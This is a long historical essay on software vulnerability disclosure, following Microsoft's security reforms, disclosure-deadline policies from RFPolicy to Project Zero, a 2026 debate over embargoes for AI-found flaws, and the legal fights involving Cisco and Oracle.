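But the two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Schneier favored giving vendors a few weeks' notice, opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily repair, and called it irresponsible, "and possibly criminal", to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He still defended publishing demonstration code.

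By Schneier's own graph, Culp has the stronger argument about Code Red. eEye released its details on the day of the patch, so they could not have sped up the patch. They could still have helped people check the patch or build detectors, and Culp's aspirin comparison overlooks both uses. But hundreds of thousands of machines were still vulnerable after the details had been public for a month, which counts against the claim that publication protects users by getting them to act.

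It counts just as much against relying on patches, the only protection Culp offered most customers. An office worker who does not know that a computer is running a web server will not patch it, so no rule about how researchers disclose flaws would have protected that person. Microsoft could have done so by leaving the web server off.

### The Gates memo and the Windows halt

Pressure on Microsoft continued after Nimda. In December 2001, the company patched another flaw that eEye had found, in Windows XP. Microsoft had been selling XP for only a couple of months and had advertised it as its safest system. The FBI issued a rare public warning about the flaw. On January 14, 2002, Menn reported in the Los Angeles Times that the company's security problems were beginning to threaten its plans (*Security Flaws May Be Pitfall for Microsoft*, 2002).

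The next day Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo announcing "Trustworthy Computing". He asked for software as dependable as electricity or the telephone, according to the full text in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). When employees had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register's writer suspected the memo was a publicity exercise, partly because Gates's example of good work was a change to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had made only after years of public embarrassment.

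Schneier wanted something more measurable. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) proposed tests for Microsoft, including whether it installed as few features as possible by default, published the details of new protocols a year before using them, set up an independent body to assess flaws found by outsiders, and stopped threatening and insulting the people who found them.

The halt in Windows development began on February 1. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described how it worked to Stevenson in September 2002, in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four instructors trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in about ten sessions in a room that held 950. For the next two months, these people did only security work. They listed possible attacks on each part of the system, reviewed the code, tried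 to break in, and looked for features that could be left off or run with fewer privileges. Each file in Windows needed an individual developer's sign-off.

That July, Gates said the halt had taken nearly two months and cost at least $100 million (Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*). Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, wrote that it lasted 10 to 12 weeks. The teams behind Office, Exchange, SQL Server and other products each stopped for a month or two between March and the summer.

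According to Lipner, the plan for Windows was older than the memo. The team of between one and two thousand people building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, had already stopped its work in November and December 2001 to look for flaws. Lipner's group copied the method, wrote a plan and schedule for Windows in December, and got approval from "pretty senior levels". I see no good reason to doubt him, since he was speaking for the company within a year of the events and it would have been more flattering to give Gates all the credit. He said the memo led every development group in the company to do the same.

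Budd thought the memo's more immediate effect was to end the product groups' resistance. He agreed that it also blunted criticism. But memos from Gates were rare and employees treated them as orders from the top, so after this one the response center could insist on fixes.

To outsiders, Microsoft did not seem completely changed, and in two cases full disclosure failed to get a fast repair. In August 2002 the programmer Mike Benham published a flaw in Internet Explorer without telling Microsoft, because he thought the company had played down an earlier one. Microsoft took two weeks to reply and said the danger was narrow, though it eventually produced a patch. Later that month Alex Gantman posted a flaw in Word to Bugtraq. Fisher (2002) reported in *A Super Response?* that there was still no patch a month later, and Microsoft was complaining that Gantman should have come to it first.

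### Slammer, Blaster and the monthly patch

The memo did not fix flaws in software that customers already had. In July 2002 Next Generation Security Software, a British company, demonstrated a flaw that Microsoft had already patched in SQL Server, its database software. The Slammer worm exploited that flaw in January 2003. Cooper (2005) wrote in *Three Cheers for Disclosure* that people considered it the fastest-spreading worm ever. Slammer's victims had had about six months to install the patch, much longer than Code Red's victims. Another worm, Blaster, struck Windows that August. Budd thought both Slammer and Blaster did more damage than the worms of 2001.

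After Slammer, many people criticized the British company for its demonstration, and it began waiting 90 days after each patch to publish details of the flaw. Cooper, the founder of NTBugtraq, approved of the delay. When the company released the details of some flaws from the previous fall, several readers dismissed them as advertising, and Cooper had not seen anyone thank the company. He suspected that most administrators relied on a few specialists to turn such details into something usable. If so, Culp was right about the typical administrator, but those specialists still needed the details.

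Microsoft's patches were part of the problem. The company had issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, and administrators had to test each patch before trusting it. Even in the week it launched Windows Server 2003, which included all the work from the halt, Microsoft released two new critical bulletins and then admitted a quality problem with another patch, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003). Culp had told Fisher that customers "pick and choose between patches", and Microsoft said customers were much more likely to install a service pack.

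In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches on the second Tuesday of every month, which people soon called Patch Tuesday. Microsoft later said it had wanted to make updates more predictable. Administrators could now set aside time and staff in advance, test all the month's patches together and restart the machines once. Microsoft could still release a patch early if a flaw was too dangerous to leave until the next scheduled date.

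Under this schedule, a patch that is ready just after one release may wait up to five weeks for the next, and anyone who already knows about the flaw can exploit it in the meantime. Attackers also know the date and can start studying the patches the day they are released. Microsoft accepted a longer wait for some patches so that more customers would install them. This was sensible after Code Red and Slammer, because both worms had attacked machines whose owners could have installed a patch weeks or months earlier.

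### The Security Development Lifecycle

The 2002 halts came late in each product's development, when changes are expensive. Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the company's senior managers authorized a permanent process in 2004 to spread the same work across all of development. The process became known as the Security Development Lifecycle, and *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes each stage.

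A Microsoft team planning a new product first asks the central security group for an adviser, called a "security buddy". While designing the product, the team lists what an attacker might want from each component, how the attacker could reach it, and what would stop the attack. Lipner and Howard's colleagues thought this exercise, known as threat modeling, was the most valuable part of the process. The team also records every feature a stranger could reach and turns off by default those most customers do not need.

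Programmers then follow rules that forbid error-prone ways of writing code. One kind of tool scans the code for common mistakes, while another feeds the program malformed data to see whether it fails. People also read the code, because the tools miss things. When the product is nearly complete, the whole team spends a period looking only for security problems, including those in code that nobody has touched for years.

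The central group carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product is finished. The main reason to involve this group is that it has no stake in the shipping date. The reviewers recheck bugs that the product team had judged harmless, and for a major product they try to break in. If they find a pattern of mistakes, the product team is supposed to address the cause.

Microsoft also uses flaws that outsiders report after release to improve the process. It looks for the underlying mistake and may change its scanning tools or review a larger part of the product. In principle, one report could lead it to remove a whole class of flaws, which is more than it did in 1997 when it disabled pwdump.

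The Lifecycle was mandatory for software that handled personal information, connected to a network, or was meant for use in organizations. Michael Howard, who wrote the paper with Lipner, told Naraine that this covered about 90 percent of the company's products (*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, 2005). A game for very young children could be exempt. Engineers on the affected products had to take security training every year.

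### Microsoft's before-and-after counts

All the figures usually cited for the program's success come from Microsoft, and they count security bulletins. In a 2004 post on Microsoft's site, Howard repeated several that Gates had announced, and Naraine reported another set the following year. The Windows rows compare two successive server systems, while the other rows each compare one product before and after a service pack that included the results of its security work.

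| Product | Period | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 | Microsoft |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 | Microsoft |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 | Microsoft |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Not stated in the report | 62 | 24 | Naraine |

The two Windows counts are hard to reconcile. Lipner and Howard say their comparison covers the year after each release. If the count of 24 bulletins for Windows Server 2003 covers that full year, 15 of them would have had to come in the last six weeks, so the counts probably used different periods or rules. Microsoft also had to rate the Windows 2000 bulletins after the fact, because it had no formal severity scale when that system came out.

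A drop from 40 to 9 is still large, but some of it may reflect less scrutiny, since customers were slow to replace their old servers and people looking for flaws had less reason to study the new one. The figures for SQL Server and Exchange partly avoid that problem because each compares a product with itself, though the easiest flaws to find in an old product may already have been found. Lipner and Howard called it premature to claim conclusively that the process worked.

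IIS is the most convincing example because Code Red had attacked it. In its 2001 advisory, eEye wrote that this was the fourth flaw it had found in IIS that gave an attacker full control, and joked that it had "run out of jokes". In the first two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued one bulletin for the version of IIS included with it, for a component that customers had to choose to install.

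The company-wide totals are much less helpful. Naraine reported that they fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, but Microsoft had issued only 60 in 2001. Thurrott called that a record, although the company's numbering for 2000 had reached 100. So the total fell steeply before Gates wrote his memo and rose in 2002, the year of the halt. The rise isn't necessarily bad news, since thousands of people spent two months looking for flaws and should have found some.

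### Bringing in the critics

The InfoSec News mailing list reposted a report by Lemos (2002) on the February training, and its editor scoffed at the idea of Microsoft teaching itself security. The editor wrote that the company would hire people like Guninski and the staff of eEye if it were serious.

By 2001 Microsoft had hired at least one outsider who knew how to find its flaws, David LeBlanc, whom it had once phoned to ask for his bug reports. Different product teams kept asking him and Howard the same questions, so the two wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*, to answer them. In December 2001 Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates and gave him a copy. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it, Howard recalled in a collection of memories that Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary.

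In 2005 Microsoft held its first BlueHat conference, where outside researchers spoke to its executives and to the engineers whose products they had been examining for flaws. A year later John Lambert, who managed a team of hackers at Microsoft, presented *Security Engineering in Windows Vista* at Black Hat (Lambert, 2006). He explained the security work in the next version of Windows and told the audience that he had also come to listen.

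### Why Microsoft changed

By November 2001, Schneier was already crediting full disclosure with changing how vendors behaved. He wrote that vendors that used to ignore flaws now fixed them as quickly as they could, and that a few were trying to build better software from the start. Larry Rogers of CERT/CC told Menn that some vendors had put resources into repairs only after someone raised the idea of going public. Rogers's remark is useful because he had no reason to flatter the hackers. But it concerns how fast vendors repair reported flaws, and a vendor can repair them quickly while still writing code carelessly. Hackers had been publishing flaws in Windows NT since 1997, but Microsoft's product groups were still making excuses to Budd in 2001.

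If the insiders are right, the worms did more to change how Microsoft built its products. Lipner said that the company first responded to Code Red and Nimda with tools to help customers secure their machines. It then asked how to "get ahead of this", which led in large part to Trustworthy Computing. Howard recalled that after the worms, the people who built Microsoft's programming tools began adding defenses, and he said he "could feel a change in the company". Budd said the worms showed that Microsoft had put too little money and effort into security. All three worked in security and may have enjoyed telling how the company came round to their view. Budd also had no part in the memo, so he is a better witness to what it changed than to why Gates wrote it. Still, their accounts agree, and Lipner gave his while the work was going on.

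Gates's reasons were partly commercial. He opened the memo with .NET and warned that people would not use Microsoft's other work unless they could trust it. Pescatore had told Menn much the same, saying "if you don't trust Microsoft, you won't use .Net". The threat was believable because Microsoft had competitors. Apache, a free alternative to IIS, had twice its market share, and Microsoft was trying to win business customers from Sun. Menn found that some companies already gave security as a reason for choosing another vendor. It is unclear how many left IIS, and eWeek reported that insurers had not changed their approach to it after Nimda. Microsoft may have been responding more to the fear of losing customers than to actual losses.

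The evidence for pressure from government buyers is weaker, since none of these insiders mentions the government as a customer. Code Red did infect computers at the Defense Department. A National Academy of Sciences panel also suggested that lawmakers consider making software companies liable for flaws in their products, but Menn reported that no such law seemed to be coming.

Some of the change had begun before the worms. Two years before the memo, Howard (2000), in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*, described a team that trained Microsoft's developers and reviewed their designs. The .NET halt began with bugs that the product's own security team had found. Microsoft's own security staff, rather than outsiders, supplied nearly every method for writing secure code that the company later made compulsory. But Howard admitted that his team could not reach enough product groups by working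 with them one at a time. The team needed someone to order the rest of the company to take part, and I think Gates would have been much slower to give that order without the worms.

If Culp was right that published instructions made the worms possible, those instructions also helped bring about Microsoft's security program, through the great damage the worms did to customers who had no say in the matter. If Maiffret was right that the worms would have come anyway, full disclosure had much less to do with the program. The file names and code that Culp found in the worms show that the worm writers borrowed from published exploits, but not what they would have done without them.

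## How disclosure deadlines were agreed

Scott Culp wanted researchers to stay silent until the vendor had a patch, however long that took, while full disclosure gave the vendor no time. A deadline is a compromise between the two. Finders today normally give vendors 45 to 90 days, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*. Researchers and coordinators set most of these deadlines without negotiating with vendors, and the one set of rules that vendors helped to write also made it easiest for a vendor to extend the deadline.

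### RFPolicy and CERT/CC's 45 days

In June 2000 a researcher calling himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote down the rules he meant to follow when reporting a flaw, and invited others to use them. *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, by Brian Martin writing as Jericho (2001), quoted the announcement. Rain Forest Puppy was tired of vendors that said "we were never given a chance" or appealed to an unwritten standard of notice. His first version gave a vendor two days to make contact, then set a five-day wait before publication.

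Rain Forest Puppy received more than 400 suggestions. In October 2000 he published *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, which gave the vendor five working days to answer the first email. An automatic reply, like the one Microsoft sent, did not count. The vendor then had to report its progress at least every five working days, and if it went silent the finder could publish. He expected vendors to give finders credit, but strongly discouraged finders from asking for money, which could look like extortion.

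RFPolicy set no deadline for the patch itself. A vendor that kept in touch and gave good reasons could take as long as it needed, "within fair reason". The policy addressed the complaint that companies never answered, but it did much less about companies that answered and then stalled. Sun, for example, kept asking RepSec for more time to fix Solaris and would have had little trouble complying with the policy.

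*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to Bugtraq on October 3, 2000, announced that CERT/CC would publish the flaws it received 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. A vendor could not extend this deadline just by keeping in touch. In 1996, CERT/CC had normally waited for a repair or workaround before publishing. Under the new policy, it still withheld exploit code. It would publish sooner if attacks were already under way, and could wait longer if the repair meant changing an established technical standard.

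CERT/CC, which was founded at the Pentagon's request, still has the 45-day limit. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that this is already a tough deadline for a large organization and that a shorter one would not realistically help. CERT/CC doesn't wait indefinitely because, when nobody publishes a flaw responsibly, the people who find it often feel that they have to go public themselves "in an attempt to coerce vendors". Its deadline was a mild form of the threat that hackers had often made to vendors.

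### The 30 days of the Organization for Internet Safety

On November 8, 2001, a month after Culp's essay, Microsoft and five security companies (Bindview, Foundstone, Guardent, @Stake and Internet Security Systems) formed a coalition against full disclosure. *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (Poulsen, 2001) reported that members would wait 30 days before publishing any details that could help an attacker. The coalition's slides, *Toward the development of industry standards for security vulnerability handling*, show that the 30 days began when the public first heard of the flaw. This period was meant to give customers time to protect themselves, and it didn't limit how long a vendor could take to produce a patch.

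Chris Wysopal of @Stake, known until recently as Weld Pond of the L0pht, was the plan's chief architect. He told Poulsen he wanted the eventual standard to be as strict for vendors as for researchers. Elias Levy called the coalition "an information cartel", because members could share the details with one another, and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement, while everyone else waited. Marc Maiffret of eEye thought it would help Microsoft "get rid of some embarrassment". Christopher Klaus, the founder of Internet Security Systems, denied that the coalition was a secret society and said it was just creating a standard.

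Martin thought Microsoft had rewritten most of RFPolicy and added a month's blackout. He contrasted a recent patch that took Microsoft ten weeks, and then crashed some customers' machines, with the company's response when a researcher named Slemko published a flaw in Passport, its online login service. Microsoft fixed that flaw in two days. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft ran Passport itself and could switch it off during the repair, but had to test a Windows patch for millions of other people's machines.

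The coalition became the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), according to the University of Fribourg archive that holds Poulsen's article. By the time it circulated draft guidelines for comment in 2003, its members included Oracle and Symantec. Datamation reported that the draft now included a timetable, under which a vendor would acknowledge a report within seven days and send an update every seven days after that. Thirty days was "a good starting point" for discussing when the patch should be ready. After the patch was released, the finder would hold back dangerous details for another 30 days. If the two sides deadlocked, they could call in an arbitrator. A finder was supposed to abandon the process only after making reasonable efforts and giving notice.

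Researchers at the Black Hat conference that summer complained that nothing would happen to a vendor that ignored the guidelines. OIS members replied that the plan was voluntary and that the public would judge such vendors, as Fisher (2003) reported in *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process*. Culp argued that the guidelines increased the pressure on Microsoft by giving finders options if it stalled. Thor Larholm, a researcher at the consultancy PivX, called them "a political tool" for blaming people who would not follow the vendors' rules. Wysopal conceded that some vendors might not do the right thing.

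Scott Blake of BindView, one of the organization's founding members, told Fisher that "the stick of full disclosure has worked" and that researchers should now be more lenient with vendors. Blake had little reason to credit full disclosure, since the organization was formed to discourage it. If he was right that vendors had improved because they feared publication, it is hard to see why they would keep improving under rules that made publication much less likely.

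### What each side gives up

Under a deadline, the finder gives up immediate publication in exchange for a limit on how long the vendor can delay. The vendor still faces publication but knows when to expect it. This helps because neither side can see what the other is doing. Without a fixed date, the finder has to guess whether engineers are working on the flaw or have forgotten about it, since a vendor that asks for more time sounds much the same in both cases.

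A finder who applies the same limit to everyone is also harder to bargain with, because if one vendor can get an extension by pleading, the next will plead too. But the finder must sometimes publish a flaw that nobody can patch yet, and customers bear much of the risk when their vendor is late. No single period suits every product either. When Google proposed a 60-day limit in 2010, one reader called this "far too generous", while another pointed out that some critical infrastructure needs a new certification after every change.

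### Tavis Ormandy and the end of "responsible" disclosure

Google's proposal followed a bitter argument about the disclosure of a Windows flaw. On June 5, 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, privately told Microsoft about a flaw in the help system of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. He then published the details and a working exploit. In *Windows Help Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft said he had done so less than four days after reporting the flaw and accused him of making broad attacks more likely. According to Threatpost's *MS Patch Tuesday*, Ormandy said that he had spent five days trying to get Microsoft to commit to a patch within 60 days, and that he went public when it would not.

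Ormandy wrote that he spoke only for himself and that Microsoft would have ignored a report without a working exploit. But he had recently reported several flaws to Adobe and let it patch them first, and Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle speculated that rivalry between Google and Microsoft had influenced the disclosure (Prince, 2010, *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters*). Ormandy had suggested a workaround, which Microsoft said attackers could easily bypass.

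Both sides could find support in what happened next. Attackers used the flaw against more than 10,000 machines, according to a Microsoft count reported in eWeek's *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues*. Microsoft released a patch 33 days after Ormandy published, although it had declined to promise one within 60 days. Publication probably made the patch more urgent, but Microsoft might have been ready by then anyway, since it had only refused to commit to a date. The attacks are easier to attribute to publication, because Microsoft had known of none when it first objected.

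On July 20, 2010, members of Google's security team, including Ormandy, published *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*. They wrote that vendors were increasingly using the idea of "responsible" disclosure to put off repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, and that attackers often found the same flaws in the meantime. They suggested that 60 days was a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. If the vendor missed the deadline, the finder would publish an analysis and any workaround. The team later added that the limit marked the point at which customers were better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for instance by turning off the affected feature, and was not meant to punish slow vendors.

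In the same week, Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" and began to speak of "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The company had been planning the change for months, according to Microsoft's *Listening on all ports*, and the drafters of an international standard on disclosure had removed the same word from its title in April. The June argument about Ormandy gave Microsoft at most another reason to go ahead.

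The old name was insulting because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Mike Reavey of Microsoft admitted this, but said the new policy was "the same thing as responsible disclosure, just renamed" (Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*). In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, a security strategist at the company, credited Wysopal with recently suggesting the term "coordinated disclosure". She also thanked Martin, who had called Microsoft's coalition a publicity stunt nine years earlier, for reviewing the idea.

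Microsoft's one real concession was that finder and vendor could now publish some details before there was a patch if attacks were already under way, as long as they worked together and concentrated on helping customers protect themselves. Moussouris also suggested that someone whose report got no response could publish a limited warning before resorting to full details. Microsoft did not accept a deadline. It wanted the two sides to agree on a period, and it asked finders to be flexible because it had to test its updates thoroughly. Moussouris wrote that even a 1 percent failure rate in testing could affect millions of customers.

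Moussouris liked attacks as a trigger because many independent observers could confirm them. Google's team worried about attacks that nobody observes. In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft accepted that limited attacks might be happening without its knowledge, but argued that exploitation became much more likely once the details were public. If unobserved attacks are common, waiting for visible ones leaves customers exposed for too long, but if they are rare, early publication mostly helps attackers who would not have found the flaw themselves. Neither company offered figures that could settle which was true.

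### Project Zero's 90 days

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Google says its general policy changed from 60 days to 90 in February 2015. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* explained that, until 2020, Project Zero could publish as soon as the vendor had fixed the flaw, or after 90 days if it had not. A vendor that worked quickly could therefore have the details of its flaw published sooner, before many customers had installed the patch.

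In 2020 Project Zero tried waiting the full 90 days in every case before publishing details of a flaw. It hoped vendors would release patches earlier to give their customers more time to install them. Willis (2021), announcing the team's next rules, reported no significant change in how long vendors took to release patches. Vendors also still worried that the details would come out before most users had installed the patch. So Project Zero kept the 90 days for making a patch and added 30 for installing it.

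| Rule | Clock | Exceptions | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0, 2000 | 5 working days to reply, then an update at least every 5 | Finder may wait longer if the vendor cooperates | Finder may publish everything |
| CERT/CC, 2000 | 45 days from the report | Sooner for attacks; later for changes to standards | CERT/CC publishes, patch or no patch, but without exploit code |
| OIS draft, 2003 | 30 days for a patch, as a starting point; 30 more before dangerous details | The two sides may agree on another period | No automatic publication; they may call in an arbitrator |
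| Project Zero, before 2020 | 90 days from the report | Earlier publication once the vendor has a fix | Project Zero publishes |
| Project Zero, 2020 | 90 days, even if the patch comes sooner | 14 extra days on request; 7 days in all for flaws under attack | Project Zero publishes the technical details |
| Project Zero, since 2021 | 90 days for the patch, then 30 for users to install it | 14 extra days on request, taken out of the 30; 7 days plus 3 for flaws under attack | Details at once if there is no patch |

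Suppose Project Zero reports a flaw to a software company on day 0. By about day 7 it publicly lists the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The company reproduces the problem, writes a patch and tests it. If it releases the patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77. If problems in testing delay the patch until day 83, Project Zero publishes the details on day 113.

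Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a company that can't release a patch within 90 days can ask for a grace period before day 90, but only if the patch will be ready by day 104. If the company releases the patch on day 100, Project Zero publishes the details on day 120, so customers have 20 days to install it instead of 30. A company that needs until day 110 gets no grace period. Project Zero publishes the details on day 90, and anyone can study the flaw for 20 days before customers have a patch.

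These rules give a vendor a strong reason to release a patch by day 90, but little reason to release it on day 40 instead of day 80, because its customers get 30 days to install it either way. The 2020 rules rewarded early patches, but with no visible effect. Vendors seem to respond more to the threat of publication before a patch than to the offer of extra time after one.

Willis admitted that the 30-day delay would make it harder for defenders to judge a flaw's importance, test the patch and write software to detect attacks. He presented 90 days as a starting point that most vendors could consistently meet, and expected to cut the two periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022. Both numbers are divisible by seven, which makes a deadline less likely to fall on a weekend. That cut had not happened by July 2025. Other organizations use the same 90-day limit, including the Open Source Security Foundation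 (OpenSSF), whose model policy calls for disclosure within 90 days, or sooner if the software's maintainers release a fix.

In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would, as a trial, publish a notice in the first week after reporting a flaw. The team had been finding flaws in chips and the software that runs them, and a chip maker's patch protects nobody until device makers pass it on. With an early notice, device makers know to expect a patch, and the public can see how long it takes to arrive. Willis accepted that the notices would bring "unwelcome noise" to vendors that have no device makers to warn. Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

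### Embargoes and flaws found by AI

Google also applied the trial to Big Sleep, its project that uses AI to find flaws. The usual risks of a long embargo are that attackers find the flaw themselves or that the secret leaks, and AI increases both.

On April 28, 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects, wrote on the oss-security mailing list that researchers using AI models were sending these projects a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that an AI model had found, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. Developers were also using public AI services to write patches and advisories. Stanley feared that if the providers trained new models on what developers typed in, details of undisclosed flaws might reach other users.

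Greg Dahlman's reply, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), defended embargoes. He pointed out that the longest one allowed for flaws reported to the site's private lists was 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a large model. He argued that others might well rediscover a flaw found by a small model on a home computer, but would find it harder to repeat a search on which Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars. He also thought that AI was lowering the cost of finding flaws faster than the cost of fixing them. In his view, publishing everything at once would interrupt maintainers more often without reducing the work.

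The next day Stanley (2026) wrote that the projects already had a 90-day limit, but that their procedures were "bursting at the seams" and handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks. Many more people could help with the patches if reports were public from the start. Colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes had told Stanley that new data took about six months to reach a public model, and that some business contracts barred it from models altogether. They added that finding flaws with AI was still slow and expensive. Stanley decided for the time being to use embargoes only when necessary and to keep warning colleagues about the AI tools.

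The point about training data is fairly reassuring for a 14-day embargo, but less so for a 90-day one. The point about cost may not last, since it weakens whenever a capable model becomes cheaper to run. The number of reports is harder to deal with because it can support either a shorter or a longer embargo. If several people are likely to find the same flaw, a long embargo mostly keeps defenders from learning about it, yet maintainers with hundreds of reports to check may need more time for each patch. In 1993, outsiders wanted flaws made public because vendors were ignoring them, whereas Stanley, who received the reports, was considering it because there were too many to handle in private.

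### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

None of these deadlines had the force of law, and a vendor could ignore them if it was willing to risk the flaw being published. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that make software or digital devices for the EU market to adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure, according to the *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting flaws. They have until December 2027 to comply fully, though some duties, such as reporting vulnerabilities, may start earlier.

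The requirement to have a disclosure policy does not set a disclosure deadline. A company could comply by publishing an address for reports and promising to work with finders, much as Microsoft did in 2010, and still disagree with a researcher about whether 90 days is enough. The researcher would no longer have to persuade the company to have a policy, but might still have to threaten publication to get a patch by a particular date.

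## Vendors that fought publication: Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft in 2026

Some vendors have accepted publication much more readily than others. By 2005 Microsoft was patching on a schedule and inviting outside researchers to speak to its engineers. That summer Cisco sued a researcher over a conference talk, and Oracle's security chief wrote that some researchers had "become the problem". In 2026 Microsoft had a public fight with a former employee who kept publishing zero-days in Windows.

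### Cisco and Michael Lynn

Cisco makes routers, the machines that direct traffic across the internet. In 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), worked out how to run his own code on one remotely. ISS had helped found the coalition against full disclosure in 2001. The flaw Lynn used was already known, but Jeff Moss wrote in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (2005) that nobody before Lynn had proved that an attacker could reliably take over a Cisco router through a flaw of this type. Lynn planned to speak in July at the Black Hat conference, which Moss founded.

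Cisco had fixed the flaw in versions of its router software released since April, according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*. But Lynn thought Cisco had done far too little to get customers to upgrade or to explain why they should, his lawyer recalled in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005). Upgrading a router can interrupt a whole network, so an administrator needs a good reason to do it. Lynn had also seen signs online that Chinese hackers were working on routers.

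ISS had approved the talk but changed its mind shortly before the conference. eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) reported that the two companies wanted to give Cisco more time, and that Cisco's representatives tore about 20 pages out of the conference materials. On July 27 Lynn quit his job and gave the talk anyway, closing it by asking whether anyone could give him a job. Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005) quoted him telling the audience "bring it on" after saying that he expected a lawsuit.

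Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat that day. ISS claimed copyright in the slides. Cisco claimed copyright in the fragments of its code that Lynn had shown, and accused him of misusing a trade secret he learned by taking its software apart. Granick, who admitted to being partisan, thought the case was weak because California's trade secret law expressly allows people to take a product apart to see how it works. She also could not believe that a court would let a company protect a flaw as a secret, and compared doing so to a carmaker hiding the fact that its car blows up when hit from behind.

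No judge ruled on those arguments, because the two sides settled within 24 hours. Lynn had to return his materials and never discuss what he had presented, according to *Cisco, ISS, Michael Lynn and Black Hat sign legal accord* (Messmer, 2005). Granick explained that Lynn was mostly willing to do what the companies asked, and that nobody wants to fight a rich corporation in court if they can avoid it. A few hours later, FBI agents came to the conference and asked about the talk, she recalled in *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005). Lynn told eWeek that he was obeying the court order but did not regret speaking (*Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw*, 2005).

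In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco objected that Lynn had ignored the industry's disclosure procedures and denied that it had sued because he identified a flaw. Cisco also promised a security advisory within a day to clear up the confusion and "resulting customer concerns". The talk therefore led Cisco to explain to customers a flaw it had fixed about three months earlier. Cisco called this its standard process, and there is no sign that it changed how it handled later flaws.

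Moss wrote in November that owners had patched thousands of routers since the talk, and that without it those machines would be unpatched "to this day". Some owners would surely have upgraded eventually, and Moss may not have been impartial, since he had just spent three months dealing with Cisco's lawyers. Still, the talk seems to have put users at little risk. Lynn left out his exploit, and according to Granick, Lynn said Cisco employees who had checked his material could not build one from it.

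### Oracle and David Litchfield

Oracle sells the database software in which many large companies and governments keep their records. In November 2001, two months before Gates's memo, its chief executive, Larry Ellison, launched an advertising campaign that called the software "Unbreakable". *34 flaws found in Oracle database software* (Vijayan, 2004) reports that David Litchfield and his brother found 20 flaws in Oracle's products on the day of the launch. Litchfield ran Next Generation Security Software, the British company later criticized over Slammer.

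Litchfield and Oracle were on friendly terms at first. In The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002), Litchfield said that Oracle had to test each patch on about sixty operating systems, and that "a couple of months is a speedy response". He also accepted the explanation from Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, that "Unbreakable" referred to fourteen independent evaluations the database had passed. Schneier, interviewed for the same article, said of Oracle's claim, "they're lying".

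In January and February 2004 Litchfield reported another 34 flaws. He said Oracle later told him that patches were available, but it seemed to be holding them back until it had a new system for releasing them. At Black Hat that July he announced that the flaws existed, without giving details that would help an attacker. Oracle spent several weeks in what *Oracle Still Sitting on Database-Security Patches* (Vaas, 2004) called "public-relations hot water", and released the patches on August 31. Oracle had largely finished the patches before Litchfield went public, so his announcement could at most have shortened the wait for their release.

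In *Complete failure of Oracle security response and utter neglect of their responsibility*, posted to Bugtraq in October 2005, Litchfield (2005) reported that several of Oracle's patches only blocked the sample exploits he had sent the company, and that a slight change made the exploits work again. Where Oracle had fixed a flaw properly, he often found the same mistake a few lines further down in the code. He had reported the broken patches in February and was still waiting for new ones.

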